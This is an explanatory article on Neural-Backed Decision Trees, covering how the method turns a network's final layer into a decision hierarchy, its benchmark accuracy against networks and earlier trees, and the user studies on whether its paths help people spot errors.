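# Neural-Backed Decision Trees: the 2020 Berkeley AI Research post and its claim about explainable AI

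## What the authors claimed and how the method works

A Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT) is an image classifier whose last stage runs as a tree of decisions. An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary neural network scores every class at once and picks the highest score. An NBDT first decides between broad groups of classes, such as animals and vehicles, then between smaller groups inside those, until it reaches a single class. Alvin Wan, Lisa Dunlap, Joseph Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the idea in a 2020 post on the BAIR Blog, "Making Decision Trees Accurate Again". According to AIhub's *BAIR blog* page, members of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab use the blog to explain their work to a general audience.

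*NBDT* (2020), a paper by Wan, Dunlap, Daniel Ho and six others, presents the technical case. They released the first version on 1 April 2020 and revised it twice. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting.

Finance and medicine need predictions that are accurate and that somebody can justify. Wan and colleagues say that earlier hybrids of trees and networks gave up one of these to get the other. They write that they "forgo this dilemma" and improve both together, with accuracy that matches or beats modern networks on standard benchmarks. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) had already called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her strongest cases came from structured data, where each column already means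 something, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. For computer vision, the harder case that NBDTs attempt, she claimed only that designers could build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

In *SegNBDT*, a follow-up that extends the method to labelling every pixel of an image, Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) name two properties that make a tree interpretable. The model makes its decisions in sequence, and each leaf stands for only one class. They also say a method loses interpretability when it takes a vote among many trees. A model with these two properties is interpretable by design, meaning that people can in principle read the computation that produces the answer.

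### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by a sequence of tests. Each inner node holds a test, the result picks a branch, and the leaf at the end holds the answer. In the simplest trees a test compares one attribute with a threshold: is the patient's temperature above 38 degrees? Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, studied a more flexible kind, in which each node tests a weighted sum of all the attributes:

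$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d + a_{d+1} > 0$$

On a plot of the data, a single-attribute test divides the points along a line parallel to one of the axes, while an oblique test can divide them at any angle. NBDTs adapt oblique tests.

Decision trees appeal to people who want explanations because a reader can follow the path from root to leaf and see the prediction as a series of intermediate decisions. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes this advantage and three weaknesses. Typical trees need tabular data or hand-engineered features, and a photograph supplies neither; whether one particular pixel is brighter than some threshold is almost no evidence of whether the photograph shows a cat. Lower nodes receive only a small fraction of the training data and tend to overfit. Classic trees also have what the survey calls "zero-tolerance of mistakes", meaning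 that after one wrong turn there is no way back to the right leaf.

A decision path can also be readable but useless. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a tree that has to learn the boundary y = x in a two-dimensional space. If each test uses a single attribute, the tree splits this simple boundary into many if-then rules, which are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network. An oblique tree, which can combine attributes in one test, needs only the test x − y > 0. A tree's readability therefore depends on how well its tests suit the problem. For images, that depends mostly on whatever turns pixels into attributes, which in an NBDT is a neural network.

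### Saliency maps and the authors' complaint

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is to leave the network alone and produce an explanation afterwards, a post-hoc explanation. The standard example is the saliency map, a picture of which pixels most influenced a prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple recipe. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$. This function is highly non-linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

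$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ gives the rate at which the score changes with one pixel value. The map shows the size of each entry, or the largest size across the three channels for a colour image. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

Wan and colleagues object that a saliency map shows which pixels mattered but not how the model used them to reach its answer. Rudin had made the same objection two years earlier, using a photograph of a dog and two saliency maps of it. One map was for the class "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they looked essentially alike. Maps that highlight the same region for both classes can't explain why the network chose the dog.

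The objection seems right but incomplete. A derivative at one point describes how a score would move under small changes, and it contains no intermediate conclusions that a person could check. The tree does contain such conclusions, but Wan and colleagues themselves acknowledged within months, in *SegNBDT*, that NBDTs have "one major limitation" in that the decision rules are not grounded in the input, so a rule such as Animal versus Vehicle is only hypothesized.

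### Building the tree

The method starts from a network that somebody has already trained. All the layers before the last one, the backbone, turn an image into a list of numbers $x$. The final layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, of the same length as $x$, and the score for that class, its logit, is the inner product

$$z_k = w_k \cdot x$$

An ordinary network computes a score for each class, called a logit, by taking the inner product of the image's features and that class's weights (leaving aside a constant for each class). It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results.

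The method uses the weight vectors of this last layer to represent the classes. If two classes have vectors pointing in similar directions, the same image features raise both scores, so the two are in that sense alike to the network. The method scales every vector to length one, then runs hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The record of merges is the induced hierarchy. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, this takes nine merges, which give nine inner nodes.

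*NBDT* argues against using the existing hierarchy in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the specific to the general, because that hierarchy reflects concepts rather than appearances. WordNet places a bird nearer to a cat than to a plane, since birds and cats are animals, but in photographs birds and planes both often appear against the sky. *NBDT* also argues against the usual practice of growing the tree from the training data, because this overfits.

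Each tree is therefore specific to one network. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues note in *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, the guide to their code package, that rerunning the clustering with a different architecture or a different set of saved weights produces a different hierarchy.

Next, each inner node needs a vector of its own. If $L(i)$ is the set of classes below node $i$, the node's vector is the plain average of theirs:

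$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k$$

A leaf simply keeps its class's vector.

The authors use words only at this step, to name the nodes. They look up all the classes beneath a node in WordNet and take the nearest ancestor those classes share. Dog and cat share the ancestors carnivore, mammal, animal and living thing, so their parent node is labeled "Carnivore", the nearest of the four. The procedure uses only the class names and never examines what the node responds to in an image. The labels also don't affect the calculation. When a class name is missing from WordNet, the package makes up an identifier for it, and training runs exactly as before. Whether the names accurately describe the nodes therefore has to be tested. The authors concede in the paper that WordNet has no good entries for some of the groupings they found, such as objects that share a shape or a setting.

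### Training and predicting

At each node the tree compares the node's children. The score of child $j$ is the inner product $n_j \cdot x$, and a softmax over the children of node $i$, written $C(i)$, gives the branch probabilities:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,n_j \cdot x}}{\sum_{j' \in C(i)} e^{\,n_{j'} \cdot x}}$$

The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. If $P_k$ is the set of inner nodes from the root down to class $k$, and $C_k(i)$ is the child of node $i$ that lies on the way to $k$, then

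$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p\big(C_k(i) \mid i\big)$$

The package prints these numbers. For a photograph of a cat, its guide shows animal 99.47%, chordate 99.20%, carnivore 99.42% and cat 99.86%, which multiply to about 98%. Every path must end at a class the model was trained on. CIFAR-10 has no bear class, so the model classifies a bear as animal, chordate, carnivore and dog, again with more than 99% at every step.

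The formula can be checked with a flat tree, in which all the classes sit directly under the root. Every path then has one step, every node vector is an original class vector, and $p(k)$ is the ordinary softmax. Any difference between the NBDT's output and the original network's must therefore come from the grouping. The developers use this flat tree for debugging.

Running a tree like this on an unmodified network would work poorly, or at least the network has had no reason to make it work. Normal training separates each class from all the others and never asks the average of the animals to stand apart from the average of the vehicles. Hence the tree supervision loss, an extra training term that rewards the tree for giving the correct class a high probability. The combined loss at training epoch $t$ is

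$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\,\mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{pred}}, D_{\text{label}}) + \omega_t\,\mathrm{CE}(D_{\text{nbdt}}, D_{\text{label}})$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, which for a single labelled image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. $D_{\text{pred}}$ holds the network's ordinary softmax probabilities and $D_{\text{nbdt}}$ the tree's path probabilities. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the second term is a sum of penalties, one for each decision on the correct path. The root lies on every path, so every training image directly affects its decision, while a node deep in the tree is directly affected only by images from the few classes below it.

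The weight $\omega_t$ grows during training and $\beta_t$ shrinks, because the tree term does harm early on, when the class vectors do not yet mean much. The paper's main text and appendix give different values for the weights. The shape of the tree stays fixed, but the class vectors change, and the node averages change with them. The authors retrain from scratch where they can reproduce the original network's accuracy, and otherwise fine-tune the existing network.

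Prediction then comes in two modes. Hard inference works like a classic decision tree, starting at the root and following the likelier branch at each step until it reaches a class. Soft inference computes $p(k)$ for every class and picks the class with the largest value. The soft mode is meant to avoid the intolerance of mistakes that Li and colleagues describe, because a doubtful decision near the root lowers a class's chances without ruling it out. The training term also has hard and soft versions. According to the package's guide, networks trained with the soft version, "oddly enough", gave the best results for both modes of inference.

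### A worked example

Suppose there are four classes, and the tree first splits Animal (cat and dog) from Vehicle (truck and ship). For some image, the final layer gives logits of 4 for cat, 0 for dog, 2.4 for truck and 2.0 for ship.

The Animal node's score is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2.0. The Vehicle node's score is the average of 2.4 and 2.0, which is 2.2. Hard inference therefore selects Vehicle, then selects truck because 2.4 is higher than 2.0, even though cat has the highest logit of the four, at 4.

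Soft inference keeps both branches open. The softmax of 2.0 and 2.2 gives Animal 45% and Vehicle 55%. Inside Animal, cat beats dog by 98% to 2%; inside Vehicle, truck beats ship by only 60% to 40%. Multiplying along the paths gives the last column here:

| Class | Logit | Ordinary softmax | Tree, soft inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Truck | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Ship | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
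| Dog | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Soft inference predicts cat, as the ordinary network does, even though the first step on cat's path, Animal, was less likely than Vehicle. Someone who sees only that path, Animal 45% and then cat 98%, would have trouble saying why cat won. It won because truck and ship divide Vehicle's 55% between them.

The two methods also give different probabilities for the group. An ordinary softmax assigns about 75% to the two animals together, while the tree's Animal node gets 45%. The gap comes from the averaging, which counts dog's logit of 0 as heavily as cat's 4. To reproduce the softmax exactly, a node's score would have to be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its classes' logits, a quantity dominated by the highest logit. The 45% is therefore not the network's probability that the image shows an animal, at least not in the sense that the 74% in its ordinary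 output is its probability for cat.

Suppose the image in the same example is a cat. The ordinary loss pushes dog's logit down because dog is a wrong answer, but the tree supervision loss pushes it up. A higher dog score raises the Animal average, which at these values reduces the loss far more than the harder choice between cat and dog increases it. Once dog's logit passes 0.4, the Animal average passes 2.2 and hard inference also answers cat. Training with the tree supervision loss therefore pushes the network to give related classes higher scores together.

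### Node scores are averaged logits

The example used nothing except the four logits, and this holds for NBDTs in general. An appendix to *NBDT* contains the short derivation. A node's vector is the average of its classes' vectors, and an inner product distributes over a sum, so

$$n_i \cdot x = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k \cdot x = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} z_k$$

Each node's score is the mean of the logits below it. Because this leaves the network's architecture unchanged, a user can add the tree to a trained network at prediction time, or remove it and read the ordinary output.

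It also limits how far the explanation can reach. Every decision in the tree is a function of the logits, which are ten numbers on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on the best-known version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Two images with the same logits take the same path, with the same percentages and labels, whatever they show. For the last step of the computation, the tree is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its output, because under hard inference the model answers by following that path. But the backbone computes the logits from the pixels before that step, and it is as opaque as it was before. Retraining changes the numbers inside it without making them easier to read. In the example, the tree shows that the vehicles had the higher average, but not why the backbone produced a 4 for cat and a 2.4 for truck.

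## How accurate the trees were in benchmark tests

The accuracy claim rests on four collections of labelled pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), TinyImageNet (two hundred) and ImageNet. For the 2021 version of *NBDT*, Wan and colleagues built trees on two strong networks of the time, a WideResNet for the three smaller collections and a small EfficientNet for ImageNet. With soft inference, which multiplies the branch probabilities along every path, the trees scored as follows:

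| Pictures | Network | Original network | NBDT | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | +0.88 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | +0.07 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | −0.63 |

The tree and the neural network it is based on are about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where they differ by seven images out of 10,000. The tree is more accurate on CIFAR-100 and slightly less accurate on ImageNet.

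The June 2020 abstract made a more modest claim, reporting 75.30% accuracy on ImageNet, almost two points below the network, and describing the trees as matching networks "to within 1-2%". That version of the paper gave the tree supervision loss a fixed weight, while the 2021 version increases the weight during training. With ResNet18, a smaller 18-layer network, the new schedule raised the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.92% to 77.09%, compared with 75.92% for the original network.

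### Tree against retrained network

The comparison with the original network slightly favors the tree, which got extra training that the network did not. Wan and colleagues could not reproduce the published WideResNet accuracy when training from scratch, so they took a WideResNet that was already trained and fine-tuned it with the tree loss.

A better baseline is the retrained network itself, run without the tree and with its highest logit taken as the answer. *NBDT* reports this comparison too. On CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet18 scores 76.96% when run normally and 77.09% as a tree, and the retrained WideResNet scores 82.87% and 82.97%. The retrained networks therefore keep nearly all of their gain over the original networks without the tree. On TinyImageNet, the retrained ResNet18 scores 66.55% normally and 64.23% as a tree, and the retrained WideResNet scores 68.51% and 67.72%.

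Training with the extra tree loss seems to be useful in itself, perhaps because it pushes related classes together. But someone who cared only about accuracy would train with this loss and then discard the tree.

### What the extra training contributes

One might think that the tree simply reads off what a trained network already knows. The ablations, in which the authors remove or replace one ingredient at a time, show otherwise. These are the ResNet18 results with soft inference:

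| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, no tree | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree, no extra loss | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree, hierarchical softmax | 93.97% | 74.09% | 61.12% |
| Tree, supervision loss with fixed weight | 94.76% | 74.92% | 62.74% |
| Tree, supervision loss with growing weight | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |

With ten classes an untouched network makes a perfectly good tree. With a hundred it loses 14 points, and with two hundred almost 19. Anyone who wants to explain an existing network with more than a few classes this way has to retrain it first, and then the tree describes the retrained network instead of the one in use. (The last TinyImageNet figure is 63.77% in the paper's appendix, a discrepancy too small to change the picture.)

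Hierarchical softmax, the older approach, has one cross-entropy penalty for each decision. Wan and colleagues present its lower scores as evidence that their tree supervision loss is better. This is a bit puzzling, because the two losses are almost the same as written. The tree supervision loss is a sum of penalties along the correct path, and their hierarchical softmax is that sum divided by the number of inner nodes. On CIFAR-10 there are nine inner nodes, and they give the hierarchical softmax ten times the weight, so the two should be nearly equal. The scores still differ by 0.79 points. Either the code differs from the formulas or gaps of this size can arise between training runs. In the second case, several of the smaller gaps in these tables mean little.

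The authors also tried building the hierarchy partway through training, which doesn't require a finished network. The best of these ResNet18 trees scored 94.88% on CIFAR-10 and 76.04% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score is a percentage point lower than with the usual method, and the authors still prefer to start from fully trained weights.

### The price of following one path

All the headline figures use soft inference. With hard inference, which follows only one branch at each node, the WideResNet tree scores 97.55% on CIFAR-10 and 82.21% on CIFAR-100, but only 64.39% on TinyImageNet, more than three points below both the soft tree and the original network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) says soft inference handles uncertainty at intermediate nodes better, which is consistent with the gap growing as the number of classes increases.

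The 2021 figures probably exaggerate the gap between soft and hard inference, though. All six hard-inference scores in that version's appendix match the June 2020 scores to the second decimal, while all six soft scores have changed. The hard scores most likely come from the older models, trained before the loss schedule improved. The June version compares soft and hard inference on the same models. In that comparison, switching from soft to hard lowers the WideResNet tree's accuracy on TinyImageNet by 2.3 points and the EfficientNet tree's accuracy on ImageNet by only about half a point, from 75.30% to 74.79%.

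### The lead over earlier trees

The 2021 paper reports that NBDTs score about 15 points higher than earlier tree-based methods on ImageNet. The closest of these is Network of Experts (NofE), a 2016 system that scored 61.29%. But NofE used AlexNet, a much older and weaker backbone than the NBDT's EfficientNet. With ResNet18 as its backbone, the NBDT scores 61.26%, no better than NofE. The 15-point lead therefore comes mostly from the improvement in backbones between AlexNet and EfficientNet.

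The NBDT researchers don't count NofE as interpretable because its trees are only two levels deep. They do count the Explainable Observer-Classifier, which reached 60.77% accuracy with a 152-layer ResNet. An NBDT does slightly better with a far smaller network.

Comparisons on a shared backbone are more informative, and they clearly favour NBDTs. The authors rebuilt the Deep Neural Decision Forest, a 2015 method that averages many trees, on ResNet18. It scored 67.18% on CIFAR-100 and 44.56% on TinyImageNet, about 10 and 20 points below the NBDT. CNN-RNN, a hierarchical classifier, scored 76.23% on CIFAR-100 with the same WideResNet as the NBDT, which scored 82.97%. Gaps this large are hard to explain by extra tuning of the authors' own method.

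### Does the shape of the tree matter?

*NBDT* compares the induced hierarchy with WordNet's and with a tree built from the network's features using information gain, the usual criterion for choosing splits that sort the training data well. In the June 2020 tables, which use one fixed-weight loss for the induced trees, ResNet18 scores 62.74% on TinyImageNet with the induced hierarchy, 60.26% with WordNet's and 52.09% with the information-gain tree. On CIFAR-100, the scores are 74.92%, 74.08% and 64.45%, in the same order.

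Using WordNet lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than a point, which is a smaller loss than one might expect from the argument that it groups concepts and ignores appearances. The information-gain result is harder to interpret, because the main results list exactly the same scores for an ordinary decision tree on ResNet18 features. The information-gain tree therefore probably differs from the others in the tests at its nodes as well as in its shape.

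Later work tested a natural control, a random tree. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built tree classifiers on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Each node decides by scoring the picture against a short list of worded concepts, such as "pointed ears". They varied only the hierarchy. On CIFAR-10, a random tree scored 90.82%, one made by NBDT's weight clustering 91.00%, and one made by clustering average CLIP image features 92.26%. On CIFAR-100 the order was the same, at 69.97%, 71.13% and 72.16%. Weight clustering's lead over the random tree was much larger on two datasets with 200 classes, at 66.24% to 60.44% on CUB-200, a set of bird species, and 70.84% to 60.35% on TinyImageNet.

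So the grouping seems to matter more when there are many classes. With ten classes, a random grouping does almost as well as a clustered one, and in such cases high accuracy is weak evidence that the groups in a tree mean anything. These trees differ from NBDTs in several ways, so the comparison may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason to judge the hierarchy on something other than accuracy.

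### Oblique trees with a better algorithm

The 2021 paper also compares its trees with OC1, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg's system for growing oblique trees. OC1 did poorly on the network's features. This may mean that a classic tree can't make good use of such features, and that a tree that can must be built with the network's own weights.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, give a different explanation. They say the older algorithms are bad at training oblique trees. Those algorithms work greedily, choosing a split at the root, dividing the data, then choosing the next splits and never revising the earlier ones. They also say that oblique trees grown this way are large and often no better than trees that test one feature at a time.

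They use Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) instead. TAO starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, then repeatedly works through the nodes from the bottom up. At each node, it finds which child would give the lower loss for each training picture that arrives there, with the rest of the tree held fixed. It then fits a linear classifier to send each picture to that child. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero, so each node's test uses few features, and TAO removes nodes whose weights are all zero.

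The test used VGG16, a well-known image network, fine-tuned on 16 ImageNet classes. The network had a test error of 6.79%. The most accurate tree on its features had an error of 7.62%, and the tree chosen for study had 7.90%, with 39 nodes and 1,366 of the 8,192 available features. A sparser tree, with exactly one leaf per class and 408 features, had 9.56%. All of these trees make hard decisions and use the network's features unchanged.

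A hard tree can come within about one percentage point of its network's accuracy without retraining the backbone. But sixteen classes such as goldfish, school bus and lion are much easier to tell apart than the thousand in full ImageNet, and a ResNet18 also makes a good NBDT without retraining when there are only ten classes.

Later work with the same algorithm has remained small in scale. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used LeNet-5, a very small network, on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Their best sparse oblique tree had 12 leaves and a test error of 11.7%, about one point worse than the network. A standard tree, which tested one feature at a time, had an error of 23.4% despite having 5,567 nodes. This difference supports the view that earlier attempts did poorly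 because of the training algorithm and the type of test used at each node.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán cannot train these trees together with the backbone network, because a hard tree's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. NBDTs avoid this problem by training on smooth path probabilities, which pass a useful gradient back to the backbone. The CIFAR-100 ablation shows how much that can matter.

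### Tree-structured classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues found that trees incorporating neural networks often trade off performance and interpretability. One such trade-off is feeding a tree a network's internal features, as NBDTs do, instead of features that people can read. Recent experiments show more precisely where the trees lose accuracy.

The tree shape now lowers accuracy very little. When Wang and Paschke removed the worded concepts from their model, what remained was close to an NBDT on frozen CLIP features. It scored 94.67% on CIFAR-10, against 94.75% for a linear probe, an ordinary one-layer classifier on the same features. On UCF-101, which has 101 classes of human action, it scored 93.73% against 94.52%, and on the bird pictures 72.14% against 72.40%. An NBDT on an untouched network lost 14 points with a similar number of classes. The difference is probably because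 each node in Wang and Paschke's model learns its own weights, while an NBDT node has to use the average of its classes' weights.

Putting the readable concepts back lowers accuracy to 92.26% on CIFAR-10, 85.44% on UCF-101 and 65.79% on the bird dataset, which is two to nine points below the linear probe.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) addresses the same loss of accuracy differently, by letting the tree leave some pictures unclassified. Its tree for the 200 bird species applies up to eight yes-or-no tests to each picture, based on 112 concepts that another network detects. Some leaves name a species, and others pass the picture to an unrestricted network that works from the pixels. The combination matches the accuracy of a concept model that uses a small neural network in place of the tree, but only when 43% of the pictures go to the unrestricted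 network. For the other 57%, the path through the tree fully determines the answer once the concepts are given.

Trees lose the most accuracy when their questions are asked in words. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that take both pictures and text: GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2. A model either chose a class directly from a list or worked down a tree one question at a time, without being able to change an earlier answer. In the main comparison, the tree was less accurate for every model on all four datasets, by 3.9 to 65.1 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.9% with the list to 76.0% with the tree on CIFAR-10, and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits.

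Perception is part of the problem. The models were about 10 to 14 points better at answering the tree's questions from a class name than from a picture of that class. A model may know that an eight has two loops and still miscount the loops in a picture, and after one wrong answer it can no longer reach the correct digit. In one exception, Qwen-VL Max did better on traffic signs with the tree (52.3%) than with either form of direct question (at most 49.0%) when the researchers added written descriptions of the classes. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

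## Whether the trees helped people understand the model

People may not learn anything from a tree just because it is accurate. For *NBDT*, the team adopted a definition that can be tested by experiment, under which a model is interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. They credit this definition to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues.

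The NBDT team is a little generous in crediting its definition of interpretability to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who write that the field has no agreed definition and treat interpretability as something that can't be measured directly. They instead measure three things it might affect: how well people can predict the model's output, how closely people follow the model when that would help them, and how well people notice its serious mistakes. The NBDT team made the last of these the definition, which seems reasonable for a method aimed at finance and medicine, where a major purpose of an explanation is to help people catch errors.

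### Do the labels describe the nodes?

A path can help someone catch a mistake only if its labels accurately describe the nodes. The labels come from WordNet and are based on the class names alone, so "Animal" is at first a guess about what a node responds to. *NBDT* describes a four-step test of such a guess. A researcher states what the node is supposed to separate, collects pictures of classes that were not in the training data but that the guess covers, such as elephants for "Animal", and runs them through the node. The researcher then counts how many take the expected branch and, if the share is low, tries another guess.

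The team ran this kind of test on a tree trained on CIFAR-10, using new classes from TinyImageNet. Accuracy was 74.79% at the node separating Animal from Vehicle and 67.78% at the node separating Carnivore from Ungulate (hoofed animals, which in CIFAR-10 means deer and horses). An ordinary network's accuracy on the same two distinctions was 66.08% and 51.37%, counting a prediction as correct if the predicted class belonged to the right group.

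So the nodes do carry some of the meaning in their labels. But random guessing would get half of these pictures right, and a label that holds for 68% of new carnivores and ungulates is a rough description. The comparison also favors the tree. The ordinary network never had the tree supervision loss, so the retrained network run without its tree would be a fairer baseline, as in the accuracy tests. The ordinary network could also fail by answering "frog" or "truck", because it chose among all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the node chose only between Carnivore and Ungulate, which cover four of them.

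Some nodes sort pictures partly by their setting. When the team sent in pictures of seashores, which contain no CIFAR-10 object, 88% ended up in a vehicle class whose pictures usually have a blue background. A picture of a bird over the sea might take the Vehicle branch for the same reason, and a reader could not tell that from the label "Vehicle".

Weaker networks also give stranger groups. The tree built from ResNet10, a smaller and less accurate network, puts frog, cat and airplane together. No WordNet noun much narrower than "object" covers all three, so a reader learns almost nothing from that node's label.

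### Spotting the wrong answer

In the survey closest to the adopted definition, people looked at three pictures and had to find the one the model had misclassified. Some people saw the tree's path with its percentages, and others saw saliency maps. The team collected 600 answers for each kind of explanation.

People gave 237 right answers out of 600 (39.5%) with the tree and 87 out of 600 (14.5%) with saliency maps. Blind guessing would get about 200 right, so the tree beat guessing by 37 answers, or about six percentage points. This is probably a real effect, since 600 independent guesses would typically produce within a dozen or so of 200 right answers, though answers about the same pictures aren't fully independent.

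If the saliency maps were merely uninformative, people would have guessed and scored about a third. They scored 14.5%, so something led them towards pictures the network had classified correctly. Without knowing what that was, it's hard to treat the three-to-one ratio as a measure of how much the tree helps, and it's safer to compare the tree's score with guessing.

The team also hid the tree's final decision, because anyone who saw the word "cat" under a picture of a dog could spot the error without an explanation. But about 37% of the tree's errors happen at the final choice between two classes. In those cases every step shown is correct, so people could only guess. If the survey pictures had the same proportion, 222 of the 600 answers were guesses, and about 74 of them would be right by luck. That leaves 163 right answers out of the other 378, or 43%. On this rough estimate, people missed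 the mistake more than half the time, even when the path showed it. Labels such as "chordate" may be part of the reason.

Even a modest gain has some value, given what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds up a fixed amount for each feature. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its output.

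To test error detection, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, showed no such difference. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout made the gap essentially disappear. The researchers attribute the gap to information overload, because people busy with the coefficients overlook what is strange about the apartment.

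The transparent regression was therefore less interpretable than the same regression presented as a black box, by the definition that the NBDT team took from this work. The researchers name classification and decision trees as untested extensions, so the result may not apply to NBDTs. But their study design would work well for testing NBDTs. One group would see an NBDT's answers with the paths, and another would see the same answers without them. The error-spotting survey compared two kinds of explanation, so it can't show how much a path helps compared with no explanation.

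*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar test of four other methods for explaining image classifiers, with nearly 1,000 participants across its studies. In the main task, people saw one picture with four predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the prediction they thought was correct. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed the class names so nobody could answer from general knowledge. The NBDT survey removed only the last name on the path, so its respondents could still compare a word like "Animal" with what they saw.

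One of the four methods was ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each node whether the picture contains something like a stored image patch. Its tree for bird species had 511 decision nodes and paths of up to ten steps. People in pilot studies found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. The NBDT surveys used CIFAR-10, where the tree has nine decision nodes. A binary tree for ImageNet's thousand classes has 999, and it is hard to judge from the surveys how people would cope with its paths.

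### Following the tree on blurred pictures

Another survey in *NBDT* measured whether people follow the tree. The team blurred pictures so heavily that people without advice classified only 163 of 600 correctly (27.2%). They then offered people the tree's answer with its path and the ordinary network's answer with a saliency map as advice. The two answers always disagreed. The tree was right in 30% of cases, the network in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%.

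With this help, people got 255 of 600 right, or 42.5%. They agreed with the tree in 312 answers (52%) and with the network in 167 (28%). The team interprets this as greater trust in the tree, and considers that an advantage of the tree.

People do seem to have trusted the tree more than the network, but the two were right equally often, so it's unclear whether they should have. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review studies of how people use AI advice and distinguish whether people trust it from whether they should. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly, while over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. We can't tell which is happening just from how often people agree with a system.

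If the answers were spread evenly over the pictures, the published totals imply that the tree was right for 180 of the 600, so at least 132 of the 312 answers that agreed with it were wrong. That is a lot of over-reliance, although people had so little information that they had few better options.

More favourably, the respondents scored 42.5%, while somebody who always followed the tree, or always followed the network, would have scored 30%. The respondents were therefore choosing between the two with some success. They may have done this by reading the path, or by checking which of the two suggested classes fitted the blurry shape better. Repeating the survey with only the two class names and no explanations would show which.

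### Which explanation people preferred

In the last survey, respondents chose which of two "experts" to trust, one explained by a tree and the other by a saliency map, on pictures where both models gave the same answer. Of the 374 who picked one over the other, 65.9% chose the tree. On pictures that the models had misclassified, 73.5% chose the tree.

The higher figure could mean that people appreciate that the path exposes the error, or that a series of sensible-looking steps makes a wrong answer more convincing. Only the first would count as interpretability under the adopted definition. A question about trust can't distinguish between the two, though if anything its wording suggests the second.

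Other experiments give reasons to put little weight on stated preference. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but they followed it no more closely. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They also preferred a model with explanations, and would give it up only for one that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. People evidently like explanations, even ones that do little to help them judge an answer.

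### Finding ambiguous labels

*NBDT* also proposes a use for the tree that doesn't depend on anyone's trust. Some pictures in ImageNet contain several objects but have only one official label, and the team looks for them with what it calls path entropy. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For the branch probabilities at node $i$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \in C(i)} p(j \mid i)\,\log_2 p(j \mid i)$$

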